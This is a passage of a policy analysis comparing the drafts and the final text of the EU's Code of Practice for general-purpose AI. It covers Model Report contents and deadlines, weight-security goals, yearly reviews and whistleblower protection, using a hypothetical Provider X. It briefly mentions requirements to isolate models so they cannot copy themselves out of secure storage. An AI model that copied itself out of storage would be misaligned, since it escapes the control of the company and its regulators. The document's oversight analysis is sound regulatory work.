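Under the first draft's Measure 13.8, the report to the AI Office had to match what the company used internally when it decided on a release. The chairs withdrew this requirement in December 2024. Some respondents had called it onerous, and the chairs accepted that it might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. Since then, companies have only had to give the reasoning behind their decision. The AI Office therefore gets less, because it reads a document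 written for a regulator and may never see the one the company's managers used. Still, the chairs' concern was reasonable, since a rule that discouraged staff from writing down their worries would have left less to report.

The required contents then grew. The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, adds several items that the second draft's list for the Model Report did not spell out:

- how the company intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything;
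- how the company expects people to use the model, and whether the company itself uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- which techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ;
- what access and resources the internal and external test teams had.

The items on internal use and future plans partly make up for automated AI research's weaker position on the list of risks. If Provider X, the invented company from earlier sections, relies on its models for most of its research, it has to describe this to the AI Office even if it concludes that nobody has lost control of them.

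Under the final text, the company must send the Model Report unredacted unless national security laws that bind it require redactions. The second draft explicitly required an unredacted Framework but did not say the same of the Model Report. Small and mid-cap companies may give less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity require.

The timing rules became looser. In both the second draft and the final text, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The second draft also encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier, but the final text dropped this. It now lets a company acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late.

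Suppose X releases Model B on Monday 1 February 2027 and uses the whole delay, so the full report is due on 22 February. Until then, the AI Office has X's justification for the release, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, an account of how X made the decision, and any technical developments that change the wider risks. It doesn't yet have the test results, the samples, or the descriptions of the safeguards and security measures, so it can't check X's justification during the first three weeks that customers are using the model.

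The delay should not give X extra time for testing. Commitment 7 still requires a company to create the Model Report before release, and Measure 1.2 requires the full risk assessment by then too. A company could use the three weeks to get internal approval for a finished report, but it would breach the Code if it used them to finish its tests. The AI Office may find it hard to tell which the company did unless it asks for dated test records.

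For updates, the delay is added to the normal five business days after the company confirms them, for a total of 20 business days. The requirements for the Model Report's content are stricter than in the second draft, but its deadlines are looser.

### Which attackers a company must be able to stop

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, defines numbered security levels for protecting weights. The second draft called for protection "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", and the chairs said they expected feedback on the choice of level. The third draft made SL3 or an equivalent the minimum.

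In the final text, Measure 6.1 has each signatory define its own Security Goal instead of meeting a set security level. The goal specifies the attackers the signatory intends to stop, which must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers it expects. The Glossary describes a non-state external threat as an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on it, starting with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the signatory.

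The final text doesn't seem to have lowered the minimum. Both drafts tied SL3 to insiders and to well-resourced, motivated non-state attackers, and the final text requires protection against the same groups. Its figures of ten professionals and €1 million fit a well-resourced criminal gang. A company cannot choose an easier goal, because the listed attackers are a minimum. But the figures also set an upper limit that "well-resourced" did not. A gang of thirty with €5 million is outside the definition, so a company has to plan for it only if it expects such an attack.

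The same wording determines whether a company must defend itself against governments. The second draft only encouraged companies that expected state-level attacks to aim for SL4 or higher. The third draft committed companies to reaching SL4 or SL5 where its measures required it. The final text is stricter than the second draft because a company that expects state-level attacks must include them in its goal, although the company makes that forecast itself. Model B is good at finding software flaws, so X would struggle to argue that no government would want to steal it.

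Other changes weakened the protection:

- **Fewer protected assets.** The third draft also covered unreleased algorithmic insights, training data and training code. The final text's specific protections cover only the parameters. General network security still makes the rest harder to steal, but a rival with the training code and the main research ideas could build a similar model without ever touching the parameters.
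- **Fewer outside reviews.** The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text calls for outside validation only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.
- **More room for substitutes.** A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. It must justify any substitute in its Model Report.

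Some of the detailed measures are new since the second draft. Companies must isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out of secure storage, check training data for signs of tampering, and periodically test the integrity of their staff. Much of the rest, such as encryption of at least 256 bits and the register of every device that holds the parameters, is nearly the same as in December 2024.

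The final text still refers to RAND's report. A company must describe in its Model Report how far its security measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as the RAND report. A company can also adopt the RAND level by name, as METR's example framework does with a minimum of SL3. Overall, the minimum attacker a company must defend against stayed about the same and state attackers became harder to ignore, but the company now has less to protect and outsiders check it less often.

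### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

The final text exempts a model from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The second draft had no such exemption.

The clause does not specify whether an "inferior" model must be worse overall or worse at everything that matters. Suppose a downloadable model scores 70 on biology tests and 50 on cyber tests, while Model B scores 61 and 58. X might call Model B inferior based on a general benchmark. The AI Office could reply that a thief would still gain a better tool for cyberattacks than any available for free. The commitment exists to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and the office's reading fits that purpose much better.

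A company must also assess each version of its model separately, because the Glossary bases such comparisons on single versions. For example, an internal version that never refuses requests might be stronger than an open rival, and so still need protection, even if the public version is weaker.

The exemption reduces what the Code requires, though the effect on public safety is probably small if the AI Office reads it narrowly. Article 55 of the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, so an exempt company needs some protection. However, the Code gives neither the company nor the AI Office a list of measures to work from.

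The Commission's first information requests, in August 2026, covered security among other subjects. The answers are confidential, so the public cannot use them to judge whether any company's protection was adequate, but they could still be useful to the AI Office. A Model Report contains the company's own description of its defences, and the Commission can request the evidence behind it, such as the results of simulated attacks, or the name of the open model that the company relies on for an exemption.

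### From six-monthly to yearly reviews

The second draft required companies to assess at least every six months whether their Framework was good enough for their current and planned models (an adequacy assessment). Six months after each model's release, they also had to assess whether they had followed the Framework (an adherence assessment). The third draft's Commitment II.9 mentions only adequacy assessments.

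Measure 1.3 of the final text covers both questions but requires the assessment every 12 months, starting from the model's release. A company must carry out the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the company's adherence to it. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss that points to an unacceptable risk, and a safeguard that has become much less effective.

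For Model B, released on 1 February 2027, the second draft would have required an adherence assessment around 1 August 2027. Under the final text, X can wait until 1 February 2028 if nothing important happens. But if attackers find a way around one of Model B's main safeguards in April 2027, X must do an assessment then. The second draft only encouraged extra reviews in such cases.

Industry critics of the second draft argued that a six-month review cycle was not based on risk and would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork. They had a point, since a review that finds no change does not improve safety. However, an event-triggered review happens only if someone notices the event. Scheduled reviews can catch gradual problems, such as a team drifting away from a procedure, and under the final text these can go undiscovered for up to twice as long.

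The AI Office also receives less information. The second draft gave it unredacted access to each adequacy assessment within five business days, while the final text gives it only the Framework and its updates. This is a loss because the assessment must now list every instance in which the company did not follow its Framework, the reasons, and a plan to fix any problem that could recur. If a company finds such instances but decides that its Framework needs no change, the AI Office learns of them only if it asks.

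The rules for individual models changed in a similar way. The second draft required companies to reassess the risks of every deployed model at least every six months, including models used only internally. The final text keeps a six-month cycle only for a company's most capable models on the market, with exceptions. An older model with millions of users may go much longer without a full reassessment, although the company must still monitor it and act if its case for accepting the risks weakens.

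Companies now have to react to events and examine their own breaches more closely, but they review less often and no longer have to send the results to the AI Office. This leaves the AI Office worse off than the companies' own risk managers.

### Staff who raise concerns

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or ignored a result. The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblowers, but the final text covers them only in its examples of a "healthy risk culture".

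| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Commitment 18 | Commitment II.13 | Examples in Measure 8.3 |
| Companies covered | Those with more than 50 employees; smaller ones encouraged | All signatories | All signatories |
| People protected | Those covered by the EU directive | Any worker | Anyone with information from work for the company |
| Subject of the report | Breaches covered by the directive | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
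| Internal channels | Written and oral | Not mentioned | Active use is one example |
| Deadlines for a reply | 7 days to acknowledge, 3 months for feedback | None | None |
| Information for staff | Any AI Office mailbox for whistleblowers | The same, at least once a year | The company's own policy, once a year, as an example |

Removing the channels and deadlines changed little, although it looks like the largest cut. Commitment 18 mostly repeated Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's law on whistleblowers, and the chairs had added the list because stakeholders wanted to see the main obligations restated. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and a recital in the final text confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect these obligations. A company that the directive requires to acknowledge a report within seven days must therefore still do so without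 the rule in the Code.

The loss of protection between the third draft and the final text is more serious. The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, while II.13 of the third draft protected any worker who told the authorities about a systemic risk, even if no one had broken a rule. Suppose an engineer at X believes that a safeguard on Model B will fail within months. Under the third draft, X would have committed not to punish her for telling the AI Office. To rely on the directive, she might have to argue that X is already breaching its duty to mitigate risk, which is a difficult legal question.

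An employee's position may be even weaker if she works outside Europe, as many researchers at the American signatories do. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, whereas II.13 had no territorial limit. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report breaches of that law or specific, substantial dangers to public health. An engineer in California might be able to use these protections, but they do not give her the general promise in the third draft.

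The final text describes retaliation more fully than Commitment II.13 in the third draft. It mentions dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile work environment, and it protects anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. But non-retaliation is now only one of seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture, joined by "and/or", so a company could try to argue that its culture is healthy because it does well on the other six. The AI Office would have good reason to reject that argument from a company that had just dismissed someone for contacting it. It would still have to show that the culture as a whole was unhealthy, whereas under II.13 the dismissal alone would have been a breach.

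The duty that contains these examples became firmer after the second draft, which only encouraged companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Both later versions require them to do so. The final text also suggests ways to measure risk culture, such as anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Even so, protection from retaliation is weaker in the final text than in the third draft.

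The final text also dropped the commitment to tell staff about any AI Office mailbox for whistleblowers. Staff can use such a mailbox only if they know it exists, and companies have little reason to advertise it unprompted.

Outside organisations can still use the examples to judge companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, cites Measure 8.3 as a standard in its review of AI companies' whistleblowing records. It credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing, in July 2024, non-disparagement clauses, which stop former employees from criticising the company. It also found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic between its summer 2025 review and November 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since people who fear retaliation may never speak up.
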